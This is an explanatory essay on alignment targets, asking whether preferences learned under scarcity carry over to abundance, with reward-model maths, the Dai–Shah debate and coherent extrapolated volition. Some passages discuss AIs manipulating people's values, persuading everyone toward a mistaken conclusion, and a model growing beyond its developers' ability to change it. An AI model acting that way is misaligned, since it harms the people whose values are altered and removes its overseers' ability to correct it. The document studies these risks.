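# Do values learned under scarcity still guide AI once scarcity and danger are gone?

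## What an alignment target is, and what scarcity and danger do to choices

Developers align AI systems with human values mostly by training them on human choices and judgements, and people made nearly all of those choices while short of time, money, health or safety. A nurse, for example, might put a fifth of her pay into savings, eat lunch standing up, and turn down a better-paid job because the contract would leave her without sick pay for six months. An AI system that managed her affairs would have years of such choices to learn from. If her income then became secure for life, machines took over the drudgery and illness stopped being a threat, the system would have to decide whether to go on saving, hurrying and playing safe on her behalf. It should if she values thrift, speed and caution for themselves, but not if they were her way of coping with too little money and time, because the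 reason for them would be gone.

Her past choices fit both readings. The same doubt applies to any AI that learns its aims from people's past choices, and it matters more as such systems gain the power to act on what they have learned.

### Alignment targets and preference data

An alignment target is whatever an AI system's makers want it to pursue or obey, such as learned preferences, an idealised version of people's will, or a written set of norms. *How to specify an alignment target* (Juggins, 2025) divides making one into three steps: having a high-level idea, writing a specification detailed enough for other people to argue over, and encoding it in a form that a training process can use. When the AI company Anthropic first trained an assistant on human feedback, it had the idea that the assistant should be helpful and harmless, but no specification. It encoded that idea largely through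 crowd workers' ratings of the assistant's answers, so in practice "helpful" meant whatever those workers rated highly. Anthropic's later method added a written constitution, though the first version of that method still used human ratings of helpfulness.

Such ratings are preference data, records of which of two or more options people chose or rated higher. They are used to train AI systems through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces to the convergence of economics, philosophy and optimal control. The records take several forms, such as a thumbs-up, a pick between two answers, or a mark on the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for its early Claude models. In *Lecture 8*, part of a course on the same technique, Lambert says most developers reduce them to one chosen and one rejected answer.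 The lecture leaves open whether labels that people produce at work apply to the people who will use the product, and whether labellers follow their own values or their instructions.

Researchers rely heavily on this material. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences in their place. They object that this reduces complex, culturally situated ideas to binary choices. The nurse's case raises a different worry, that a preference formed under pressure partly reflects that pressure. Some developers now replace human labellers with AI judges, but this does not obviously help, since those judges learned from text that people wrote under the same limits.

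### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model is trained on preference data to score any output or outcome. Developers then train another model to get higher scores. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) wrote that the purpose was to separate what an AI should achieve from how it achieves it. They expected the method to work for any user's preferences, given enough feedback, and deliberately left aside whose preferences it should serve.

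Suppose someone asks an assistant what to do with a small inheritance. Answer A recommends an emergency fund. Answer B recommends six months off work to learn the cello. A paid rater picks A. The reward model gives each answer a number, r(A) and r(B), and a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns the two numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

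If the scores are equal, the probability that the rater prefers A is one half. If A scores one point higher, it is 73 per cent, and if A scores three points higher, 95 per cent. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' actual choices more probable, usually by minimising a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each choice. If the rater chose A, the penalty is 0.31 when A is one point ahead and 1.31 when A is one point behind. After many thousands of comparisons, the model can score answers that no rater has seen.

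The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a question changes no prediction. Scores of 2 and 1 predict the same choice as scores of 102 and 101. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, therefore calls a reward model a proxy trained from comparisons and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute measure of worth. So the inheritance comparison doesn't show how good the questioner's situation is, or how it compares with one in which nobody needs an emergency fund. It also doesn't show whether the rater preferred A because security matters in itself, or because rent is due.

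The score is an approximation even for the world that produced it, for reasons unrelated to abundance. A theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern shows that a single number can represent someone's preferences if those preferences meet certain consistency conditions. Lambert points out that the preferences in real training data meet hardly any of these conditions. They change over time, depend on how a question is framed, and can be circular on complex questions.

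When that world changes, the model faces distribution shift, a difference between the cases it was trained on and the cases it is used on. Leike and colleagues listed poor performance outside the training distribution among the known weaknesses of machine learning, though they thought it compatible with their bet that AI can learn people's intentions. Some of the shift would come from questions no rater has judged, such as how to spend four hundred years in good health. The right answers to familiar questions can also change. Someone might still ask "What should I do with an inheritance?" in a world where an emergency fund serves no purpose. That seems the worse problem, because nothing in the input would show that the world has changed.

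### Scarcity and danger as binding constraints

*Lesson 52* (2025), a set of course notes on linear programming, calls a constraint binding if its two sides are equal at the best solution. A budget, for example, is binding when all the money is spent. Applied to people, a constraint is binding if they would choose differently without it. A constraint's shadow price is how much better off the chooser would be if the limit were one unit looser. Brown University's *Lecture 10* (2022) compares the shadow price to a derivative, since it measures a rate of change.

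Suppose the nurse values reading to her daughter at 5 points an hour, for up to two hours, after which the child is asleep. She values playing the piano at 3 points an hour, also for up to two hours, after which her hands are tired. With two free hours in the evening, she spends both reading and gets 10 points. A third hour would go to the piano and bring the total to 13, so the shadow price of an hour is 3. With four hours, she has time for everything and gets 16 points. A fifth hour would add nothing, so the shadow price is zero. *Sensitivity Analysis 2*, a set of lecture slides, states that this is true of every constraint that does not bind.

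Someone who had watched only her two-hour evenings would have no evidence that she likes the piano. Her values are the same on the longer evening, but she spends the time quite differently. Even a correct shadow price can give the wrong answer. At 3 points per hour, ten extra hours would seem to bring her total to 40, but the true total is 16. According to the slides, shadow prices hold only for changes within a certain range. An AI that learned its trade-offs from tired people with two hours to spare has learned shadow prices, and abundance would take it far outside the range where they hold.

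Danger affects choices in a similar way, though it is less obviously a limit. Suppose the nurse has $1,500 in the bank and will lose her flat if she ends up in debt. A friend offers her a coin toss in which she would win $3,000 or lose $2,000. On average she would gain $500, but she sensibly refuses because she would have a 50% chance of losing her home. If her home were guaranteed, she might accept. An observer who concluded that she dislikes risk would have mistaken her need to keep her home for a general preference. But many people with secure incomes also refuse bets like this, so the danger may not fully explain her refusal.

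### What abundance would and would not remove

Abundance here means a condition in which limits of material, labour, health and safety no longer bind most choices. Material want, disease, drudgery and most physical risk would disappear. In the piano example's terms, the shadow price of another meal, dose of medicine or hour of somebody's help would fall to about zero. This limiting case goes further than economists tend to predict. *AI and the Economy* (2026) forecasts that information, design, analysis and prediction will become cheap, while land, energy, physical resources and human time stay limited.

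Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) gives a formula that shows how much a change like this can do to choices without touching values. Let K be the quantity of goods that machines make, and L the quantity of things people want from other people, such as live concerts. A person's utility is

u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

For someone who has no K or L, a little K is worth ten times as much as a little L, so a poor buyer spends everything on K, the machine-made goods. Someone who already has five units of K and one of L gains only about 0.07 per unit from a little more K, but about 0.37 from a little more L. L is now worth more than five times as much as K, though the formula hasn't changed. An AI that had learned the whole formula would adjust, but one that had learned only the poor buyer's habits would keep delivering machine-made goods to someone who wanted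 a concert.

Some things stay scarce however much machines produce. Forethought lists natural beaches, historical artefacts and clear flight paths. It also includes what it calls contest goods, such as legal services, marketing and weapons, which people value by comparison with what their rivals have. Time stays scarce too. Everyone still has only 24 hours in a day, and the better the alternatives become, the more people give up by spending an hour on any one of them. So the nurse might still hurry in a world of plenty, but now because she has better ways to spend her time.

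Some things can only come from other people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that, as abundance meets more needs, economic value will move towards status and another person's undivided attention. Status is a positional good, meaning that its worth depends on having more of it than others. *What will be scarce?*, by the economist Imas, reports experiments in which people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product once they learned that a random group of others would be unable to get it. The product was identical and the buyers were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off. This evidence is striking, but the buyers had lived their whole lives under scarcity, so their choices are open to the same doubt as the nurse's. Consent is a stronger example of something only other people can give, because a friend, a lover or a voter can still say no, and a machine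 that manufactured their agreement would not have supplied what the person wanted.

### Supposing that an AI hits its target

Alignment target analysis examines what would happen if engineers hit a proposed target for an AI exactly. Much of AI safety research instead studies whether an AI will do what its makers intend. *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, a post that builds on work by Thomas Cederborg, illustrates the method with a version of coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown further together. In this version, delegates representing people's extrapolated wishes negotiate in a parliament. For years nobody noticed that the negotiation rules give the most power to anyone who wants everybody else hurt as badly as possible.

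The rules came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal for how a single person could weigh several ethical theories against one another. They did no harm there, since hardly anyone believes a theory that demands punishing other theories. The flaw appeared when the rules were applied to billions of people, some of whom do want to hurt others. Values learned under scarcity would also end up, as these rules did, in a setting that nobody designed them for.

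To apply the method to those values, we imagine an AI that pursues the preferences people have shown so far, without error or disobedience, and then we remove scarcity and danger. The AI may pile up reserves for the nurse that she will never need. The post concedes that finding a flaw in a target is much easier than showing that a target is good, so the method is better at ruling out proposals than at approving them.

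How much this matters depends on what kind of AI people build. If it follows instructions, the nurse can tell it to stop saving. Juggins counts instruction-following as a fully dynamic target, which means people can keep changing it. An AI that acts on its own reading of human values, which *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* calls a Sovereign AI, might never ask her. The question matters most for such systems, but perhaps nobody will build one. A commenter on the post expected governments and armed forces to be extremely reluctant to hand over power irreversibly.

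Instruction-following narrows the problem but doesn't remove it. An assistant given large enough tasks has to interpret "what we want", and the post argues that any definition it uses already settles important choices. Targets can also become permanent by accident. A laboratory might update its target with each new model until one model is too capable for the laboratory's training methods to change. Juggins observes that the last target would then stay for good. If that happened before scarcity eased, the permanent target would reflect the values of a scarce world.

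Some researchers think the question could matter in practice well before anything like full abundance. *AI and the Economy*, from September 2026, describes a wide range of cognitive services that AI can increasingly produce at very low marginal cost. If that continues, the limits on knowledge work will loosen while other limits remain, and developers will have to choose alignment targets in the meantime.

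People who have thought about the problem disagree about where to look for an answer. Some hold that values reach beyond the conditions that formed them, so that a good enough model of the nurse would cope with her new life. Others think that values fit those conditions and give little guidance outside them. One proposal is to aim at what people would want without scarcity, and another is to stop trying to satisfy preferences and have AI follow norms that people can revise. These views part on five questions:

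- whether choices made under limits reveal what people want without them
- how reward models behave outside their training data
- whether people's values change when scarcity and danger ease
- whether an AI could satisfy everyone's preferences at once
- which values lose their point when nothing is scarce or dangerous, the subject of Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*

Little research tests the whole problem directly. Experiments on reward models are relevant to one part of it, studies of people who became richer or safer offer an analogy, and much of the rest is philosophical argument.

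## Two opposed views on whether values reach beyond the conditions that formed them

An AI could use the nurse's present values to run a life of plenty only if those values determine at least part of how such a life should go. Some writers doubt that anyone's values can do this. Others expect values to carry over, or people to reason their way to better ones as they go. The two sides agree on more than it first appears, and they differ mainly over how far to trust slow, careful thought.

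### Moral views that agree on ordinary cases

In the 2018 essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, the blogger Scott Alexander used the word "happiness" to examine the problem. Scandinavian countries come out happiest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask how much positive emotion people feel, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life is. The word still has meaning, since hardly anyone doubts that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain.

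A child learns what happiness means from cases like the millionaire and the prisoner, on which all the measures agree. She can't learn from those cases whether happiness is satisfaction with life or good feeling. She will still have an opinion about whether Finland is happier than Costa Rica, and another child who learned from the same cases may have the opposite opinion. In Alexander's illustration, Finland scores 5 and Costa Rica 4 on one person's concept of happiness, while Costa Rica scores 5 and Finland 4.5 on the other's. The two could agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness and never find out that they mean different things by it.

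Alexander thinks morality works the same way, with moral theories agreeing on ordinary cases and diverging at the extremes. Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much wellbeing they produce, agree with religious believers and with people who live by moral rules that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. Nobody would find a moral theory plausible if it got such cases wrong. In his caricatures of the extremes, the utilitarian wants a universe tiled with rats on heroin, and the believer wants an eternity of singing praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares moral theories to the train lines of the San Francisco Bay Area. It doesn't matter which train a passenger takes between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but after that the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map.

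This would be a problem even if everybody shared one set of intuitions, because each person follows several lines of moral reasoning at once. Alexander gives the example of creating and destroying people, which is hard now but which technology might make easy. While it is hard, a utilitarian can get by without deciding how many people there should be. Once it is easy, utilitarianism splits into a version that favours creating as many happy people as possible and a version that favours creating none, and he finds both awful.

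Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives a reason to think that scarcity produces much of today's agreement about values. Health, wealth and autonomy are useful for almost any purpose, so people with different ultimate aims want more of them. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what you want will both want people to be healthy. Once everyone is healthy, the two have to pursue their ultimate aims more directly, and these may conflict. A life optimised for pleasure might be undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, which the second person would consider a poor life. Forethought also points out that people conform because they need others to trade and cooperate with them. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People whose machines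 supplied everything would need their neighbours' goodwill less, and might conform less.

Alexander limits his argument to people who, like him, think morality has something to do with our conception of it. If there are moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone thinks, people should find them and act on them. But this exception doesn't cover an AI that learns from preference data, because its training gives it people's conceptions of what is good, even if such facts exist.

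### Values that make sense only in a small region

Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety and decision theory, made a more drastic claim in the 2018 post *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*. Machine learning systems often go wrong under distribution shift and on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool them. Dai saw no reason to expect the human brain's way of valuing things to be free of either weakness.

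Unlike Alexander, whose passengers arrive somewhere definite, Dai suspects that a person's values "make sense" only in a small region of possible situations and give more or less random answers elsewhere. Before comparing people with machine learning systems, Dai had pictured them as having something like software bugs, which show up in rare cases. Afterwards Dai pictured a small patch of sensible behaviour surrounded by bad behaviour.

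An AI that sincerely tried to help people could push them outside the conditions that formed their values. It might give them power and novelty faster than their moral development could keep up, or offer them options that some part of their motivation can't resist, as social media already does to a lesser degree. It might produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai's most troubling suggestion is that simply trying to find out what people most want could amount to a search for adversarial examples.

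An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the nurse's reactions to familiar ways of life go up to 8 out of 10, and her reaction to any truly strange one is a random number between 0 and 10, unrelated to how good it would be for her. Each strange option then has a 20% chance of beating everything familiar. If the AI considers ten of them, the chance that at least one does is 89%, and with twenty it is 99%. The AI would then move her into that life because of a meaningless number, a mistake it would be less likely to make if it considered fewer options.

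The second problem Dai considers neglected is deliberate manipulation. If many people have their own AIs, each person has an incentive to use them to change other people's values. An AI can easily learn to do this, because it can check whether the target now holds the values it was trying to instil. Defending someone is much harder, because nobody knows how to specify the difference between manipulation and a useful argument. A person could refuse all outside contact, but that would also end their moral development. People with simple, fixed values lose little by blocking everything out, so they have an advantage over people who are still unsure what matters.

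Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, at first saw this as an instance of a wider problem, that AIs working for different owners might fight. Dai replied that very capable AIs might cooperate well, but on terms that reflected their relative power, and that this would again favour simple values. In *Alignment Newsletter 38*, Shah called the reply plausible but was not confident either way.

### The replies to Dai

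Shah also wrote the fullest case against Dai's comparison, in the discussion of the post. Shah conceded a lot, expecting people's quick, intuitive value judgements to be "horribly wrong anywhere outside of current environments", but disagreed about explicit reasoning. Shah argued that people have some sense of what they know and don't know, so they should be able to notice that a case is strange and stop trusting their first reaction. Explicit reasoning also already works in surroundings very unlike those in which humans evolved, whereas an image classifier can fail on a picture almost identical to ones it has learned from.

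That record is very good on matters of fact. A nurse can work out the right dose of a drug that no forager ever encountered, and she can check the result. It is harder to tell whether people have reasoned equally well about what to value, because they have to judge that by the values they ended up with. Forethought makes this point about moral progress in general. The abolition of slavery and the spread of democracy look like improvements to people shaped by modern values, but by that standard any move towards modern values trivially counts as progress. Forethought adds that part of this progress came from wronged groups speaking up for themselves, which chickens can't do and digital minds might not do if their designers built them never to complain.

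Dai accepted that careful reasoning might eventually reach correct judgements, given enough time and friendly company, but thought it could go wrong for long periods and that perhaps only a small fraction of people would ever succeed. Intuition and reasoning can check each other, since people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can err in the same direction, as when someone reasons towards a conclusion they already want, or people can be so confident in one that they override the other. Dai offered Nazism, cults and conspiracy theories as possible cases in which human persuaders had overcome this check, and doubted that it would hold against a far stronger optimiser. Shah mostly agreed about persuasive but mistaken arguments, and added a discouraging parallel from machine learning, where the same adversarial example often fools neural networks with quite different designs, so combining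 several of them gives little protection.

Shah also replied that researchers who hope to improve safety step by step, as AI becomes more capable, don't have to solve this problem yet and can "outsource it to the future". Dai thought this reasonable as long as they acknowledge that somebody will have to solve it. Another participant, who was working on getting AI to do what its users intend, accepted that some inputs make people behave badly and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating values. That researcher saw only a mild remaining disagreement with Dai, over which problem most deserved attention.

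Leaving the problem to successors works only if they are wiser and can still change things. Forethought offers some hope that they will be wiser, since with enough AI, each person could run billions of processes of reflection, each simulating millions of years of thought. But people who start in different places and reflect in different ways may reach very different conclusions without having made any mistake. They may also dislike the results. Forethought compares the difficulty of explaining them to that of persuading a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC that online privacy matters. Even wiser successors could be unable to change things if a target became permanent by accident or an earlier generation made a lasting decision.

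In an interview summarised in *Alignment Newsletter 38*, Shah expected, and wanted, people's stated preferences to change as they learned more, so Shah wasn't claiming that present preferences fit any future. The interview also raised the possibility of an AI that keeps relearning people's goals as their surroundings change, which nobody yet knew how to build. On this account, people bring to new conditions mainly an ability to revise their values. That is a weaker defence of reward models than of people, because a rater's thumbs-up is closer to the quick reaction that Shah distrusted than to the careful reasoning that Shah relied on, and a reward model can't revise what it has learned once training ends.

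### Whether selfish wants run out

Another argument for optimism makes no assumptions about how well people reason. Most people want things for themselves and also care at least a little about the good of others. Their wants for themselves are satisfied fairly early, but there is nearly always somebody else to help. So as the world becomes very rich, a growing share of its resources should go to moral purposes. Forethought sets out this argument and accepts part of it.

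A small model shows how strong the effect could be. Let s be what someone spends on herself and a what she spends on others, and let her utility be

u(s, a) = ln(s) + 0.001a

Once she has spent s on herself, one more unit spent on herself adds about 1/s, while one more unit spent on others always adds 0.001. She therefore spends her first 1,000 on herself and everything beyond that on others. With a fortune of 100 she gives nothing, with 2,000 she gives half, and with a million she gives 99.9%, although her values haven't changed.

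A weak concern can have even more influence when many people share it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that if enough people care even slightly about a common goal, they may shift all their spending to it. If a million people each agree to contribute on condition that the others do, each of them in effect buys a million units of progress for the price of one. How selfish people are would then matter less than what they agree on.

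But the result changes if the same woman also values owning galaxies at 0.0011 per unit spent. She now spends about 909 units on herself and the rest on galaxies, and other people get nothing. When her fortune was 100, she would have spent everything on herself with or without this want, so her choices then contained no information about the weights that would decide how nearly all of a rich world's resources are used. Real people of modest means do give something away, so their choices contain some information about these weights, but a gift to a neighbour may come from affection or a concern for reputation, neither of which has to grow with wealth.

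*Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* describes a character in much the same position. He most wants to fill the universe with "orgasmium", matter arranged to feel pleasure. As long as he can't, he is largely indistinguishable from anybody else. If a superintelligent AI took on his values, the future would be very simple, even though his values are as complex as anyone's. The post suggests that real people may be similar, with many wants that can be satiated and only a few that can't.

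In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, Forethought objects that the few who still want more may not be morally motivated. Its example is people who collect galaxies like stamps. Someone might also want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or more and more shrines to their own image, or a larger galactic art installation than a rival has. Others might spend without limit on a mistaken ideology. People who care about the distant future save more, so their share of the world's wealth should grow, but a patient person can have almost any aim.

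The evidence about the rich is discouraging, though weak. Forethought puts billionaires' total wealth at around $16 trillion. A real return of 5% would give them $800 billion a year without touching the principal, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that return. *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, by Barnett (2023), cites figures in which the median American household puts 3.1% of its spending into gifts and charity. Barnett adds that people today are many times richer than their ancestors but still spend mostly on themselves, their families and their friends. A reader replied that selfish wants would surely be easy to satisfy over a million years, but admitted that this might be a failure of imagination.

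Billionaires are an imperfect test, because they still grow old, face danger and compete with one another for rank. In the model above, someone with a fortune of 1,050 gives away only about 5%, so low giving now is equally compatible with very high giving later and with wants that never run out. We can't tell from someone's spending which of their insatiable wants is strongest until they are rich enough to have satisfied all their other wants.

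### What greater resources do by themselves

Whether a slightly wrong set of values leads to disaster once the AI pursuing it is powerful enough depends on how the values are wrong, though people sometimes argue as if disaster must follow. A little geometry helps to show why the kind of error matters.

We can represent possible lives as points in space, with the nurse's present life at the centre, and her values as a direction, so that a life is better the further it lies that way. Suppose an AI has learned a direction 18 degrees off from hers. When it compares two random lives, it agrees with her if moving from one to the other is an improvement by both sets of values or a loss by both. They disagree for 18 degrees out of every 180, so they agree 90% of the time (1 − 18/180).

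Now let the AI bring about any life within a distance R of her present one. It goes as far as it can in the direction it has learned. Measured in hers, it gets R cos 18°, or about 0.95R, when the best life available would have given her R. The loss is

R(1 − cos 18°) ≈ 0.05R

or about 5% of what she could have had. That is true if R is 1 and also if R is a billion. A thousand times the resources gives her a thousand times the benefit, and the AI's mistake costs the same share as before.

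Forethought uses a similar analogy to support a more pessimistic conclusion. Two people who start at the same spot and walk 10 metres in any direction are still close together, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction leaves them far apart. If their paths differ by 18 degrees, the gap grows from about 3 metres to 31 miles, though each has also travelled 95 miles in the other's direction. Which distance matters depends on how value is spread over possible futures. Forethought believes that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value. If that is right, missing by 31 miles could mean losing nearly all of it.

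The 5% loss also depends on which combinations of goods are available. Suppose the nurse has a fixed number of free hours to divide between company and solitude. She values company at 0.81 an hour and solitude at 0.59, and the AI has learned these two values the wrong way round. Its value function is again 18 degrees from hers, but it gives her only solitude, and the loss is 27%. When the available options form a sphere, the best choice is usually a mix of goods, but when the total hours are fixed, it is to spend them all on whichever good is valued more. The share lost is again the same however many hours she has.

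Two errors that are both about 5% at first can have very different results. The danger is far greater when benefit does not rise in proportion to the amount of help. Suppose a machine gives the nurse x hours of help each week, and this is worth x − x²/20 to her, because with too much help she has nothing left to do. An AI that has seen her accept only an hour or so might learn that each hour is worth 1. At one hour, it predicts a benefit of 1 when the true benefit is 0.95, an error of about 5%. Her benefit peaks at 5 with ten hours of help and falls to zero at twenty. At forty hours, the AI predicts a benefit of 40, but the true benefit is −40.

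Alexander noticed the same difference in his own essay. Its title refers to how strongly correlated qualities diverge in extreme cases. For example, the person with the strongest arm seldom has the strongest grip, but does have a good one. He doubted that one moral theory's best outcome would similarly be good under another. A religious believer would see turning the universe into blissful nervous tissue as an abomination rather than the second-best outcome. Alexander therefore switched his analogy from arms and grips to train lines.

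A commenter on the essay proposed keeping every set of values that fits the ordinary cases, scaling the sets so that they roughly agree there, and choosing the option whose lowest score across them is highest. For two value functions 18 degrees apart, this means steering halfway between them, which loses 1.2% of the achievable value whichever is right. For the train lines, it means getting off at West Oakland. This cautious method guarantees an outcome no worse than ordinary life, provided the right values are among those it started with. It gives up little if the sets of values differ only by a small angle, but it gives up most of what abundance had to offer if they split as the train lines do.

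### Whether a value system can be wrong about itself

One reader of Dai's post thought the worry was confused. The reader argued that an image classifier can be wrong because there is a fact about what the picture shows, whereas nothing outside a person's values could make them wrong, since in alignment those values are the standard. Even if they ranked two alien situations arbitrarily, the ranking would not be a mistake. The reader also doubted that they would produce such a ranking. The reader expected to feel indifferent between two completely alien situations and to form a preference only after learning more, which would be a change in knowledge, not in values.

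Dai had no definitive answer, but pointed out that people already treat some of their values as more arbitrary than others. Values learned in childhood about familiar situations, or values with deep philosophical support, seem to deserve more respect than a value caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain. A preference that comes from random extrapolation is more like the value caused by the cosmic ray. Philosophy might also show whether there is a right way to extend the less arbitrary values to new cases.

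Dai partly conceded the other point, allowing that our values may apply to our mental models of the world and not to the world directly. If so, we can't evaluate a sufficiently alien situation at all, because we can't form a model of it. But we can also be fooled into forming false models. Dai suggested that many ineffective charities may work this way, by appealing to the part of the brain that judges how much good a person is doing, so that a donor who values helping people can give generously without helping anyone.

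In the comments under Alexander's essay, one reader asked how he could be disgusted by both extreme versions of utilitarianism if he had no real moral system to produce the disgust. Another, gjm, answered that an immediate reaction isn't yet a moral judgement. Someone may feel more strongly about killing a cute animal than an ugly one, think about it, and decide that cuteness is irrelevant. So a person can have strong reactions to a case and, after careful thought, no judgement about it. This seems to answer the objection. A value system can be wrong by its own standards if it includes a standard for correcting first reactions, and most people's value systems do.

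Another reply to Dai posed a dilemma. If people can never identify the situations in which their values go wrong, the problem is hopeless. If they can, their complete values already contain the correction, and an AI that modelled those values accurately would have it too. But the correction may come too late. People often recognise an addiction only after it has taken hold, and an AI acting on a large scale might do something irreversible before anyone had second thoughts. The AI would also need to have learned those second thoughts, and preference data contains them only when people went back and changed their ratings.

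### What would tell the two views apart

The question is partly empirical. If careful reasoning carries values over to new conditions, people who think hard about an unfamiliar case should tend to reach similar judgements whichever arguments they hear first. If Dai is right, their conclusions should depend heavily on the order of the arguments and on who makes them. Researchers could test this now on a small scale by giving different groups the same arguments about a strange future in different orders and letting them discuss it for weeks. Forethought expects conclusions to diverge unless there are objective moral facts to find. It argues that even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on exactly which experiences are best.

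Shah's claim that people can tell when a case is strange needs a separate test. Researchers could ask people to predict what they would want if they were rich and safe, and how confident they are in that prediction, then return to those who later became so. If Shah is right, confidence should have been lowest where the predictions turned out worst. Surveys of how values shift as countries grow richer provide only indirect evidence, since they mostly compare different people and don't ask anyone to predict. Experiments on reward models address a narrower question, whether learned scores tilt or bend on inputs further from the training data.

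But agreement would not prove Shah right, because one very persuasive AI could lead everyone to the same mistaken conclusion. Asking people in a world of plenty whether they were happy with how it turned out would not help much either, since people whose values an AI had corrupted would probably say yes. A fair test would need some people who had thought the matter through without the AI's help.

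## The view that AI should aim at what people would want without scarcity

If scarcity and fear distort people's choices, an obvious remedy is to have AI aim at what people would choose without those pressures. The nurse's thrift would then count only if she would stay thrifty once she was secure. This makes the alignment target a hypothetical version of the nurse, and someone has to specify how to derive that version from the real one.

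Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (CEV is short for coherent extrapolated volition), defends the idea with a deliberately hard case. A ruler who depends on a few powerful supporters has to buy them off and crush his rivals, whatever he would personally like. Habryka therefore expects that Putin would probably want a world of flourishing people if he no longer needed to hold on to power and had time to grow wiser. One commenter replied that plenty of people enjoy dominating others for its own sake, and that a believer who wants sinners to burn in hell might still want it after losing the belief in God that gave rise to the wish. Thrift could likewise persist after the scarcity that made it useful is gone. Neither side had much evidence beyond impressions of what people are like.

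### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known version of the proposal is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He introduced it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. To find someone's volition, an AI would model their mind, change the model in specified ways, and see what the changed person would want.

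Yudkowsky listed four changes to the modelled person, who knows more, thinks faster, is closer to the person they wish they were, and has grown up further in the company of others. To illustrate the third change, he supposed that Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. The AI finds that Fred's real motive is hatred of Steve, but also that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. When the AI reduces the hatred in its model, the modelled Fred is horrified by the plan, so killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

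None of the four changes makes anyone rich or safe, so they remove the influence of scarcity only indirectly. A nurse who knew more would know that her income was now secure for life, so she would have no reason to save purely as a precaution. She might still fear debt. If she sees that fear as a burden, the AI should reduce it in its model of her, as it did with Fred's hatred, but if she is proud of her prudence, the fear stays. Extrapolated volition therefore removes the effects of scarcity that people reject in themselves and keeps those they have come to admire.

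Yudkowsky gave makeshift names to three difficulties. "Spread" means that the answer depends on chance or on things the AI can't work out. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone will complain whether or not they get a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The distance is short if the result is that the nurse can stop saving for an illness she will never have, because she would readily agree. If the distance were long, she would find her own extrapolated wish incomprehensible.

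He wanted the wishes of our far-future selves to have much more power to prevent things than to bring them about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that those selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand. That would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake.

### Where people's extrapolated wishes conflict

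Coherence, in Yudkowsky's sense, is strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, provided the wishes are clear and predictable and meet no strong opposition. It differs from a majority vote because strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky gave no formula, but if each person's preference were weighted by its strength, 10 people who cared eight points each would outweigh 60 who cared one point each, by 80 to 60.

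He had some reasons to expect agreement. Many disputes rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, which extrapolation would correct. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, since each side hates the other, while the wishes of people who love everybody add up. But he didn't assume people would agree. Where their wishes diverge, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If they diverge on everything, then humanity as a whole doesn't want anything, and the AI should shut down safely instead of inventing an answer.

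Yudkowsky's later statement of the idea, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* on Arbital, gives an everyday example. However much they learned, nearly everyone would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that. They would probably still disagree about pizza toppings, so it should leave those alone.

A majority might also agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky accepted that if 80% of people were selfish at heart, they might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create and torture artificial people. The main safeguard he considered was a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Judging would be hard if, as he thought, any good future was bound to contain something that would horrify people now. He supposed that even most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial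 marriage. A judge who had worked all her life might likewise mistake a society without jobs for a disaster.

Yudkowsky has never treated the details as settled. He declared the essay obsolete in its own text two days after writing it, because he had confused a procedure for asking what future humanity wants with a description of that future. His rules about coherence suited a description, and might make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he described the task as superposing all the states of settled reflection that humanity might reach, and writing the new AI code with the most coherent support among them.

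On Arbital, he still presents extrapolated volition as the ideal target for a superintelligence that people can align perfectly, but says it is far too difficult for a first attempt. He recommends that the first such AI carry out limited tasks instead. In 2023 he conceded Cederborg's point that the parliamentary version gives too much power to people who want others hurt.

### The philosophers' ideal advisers

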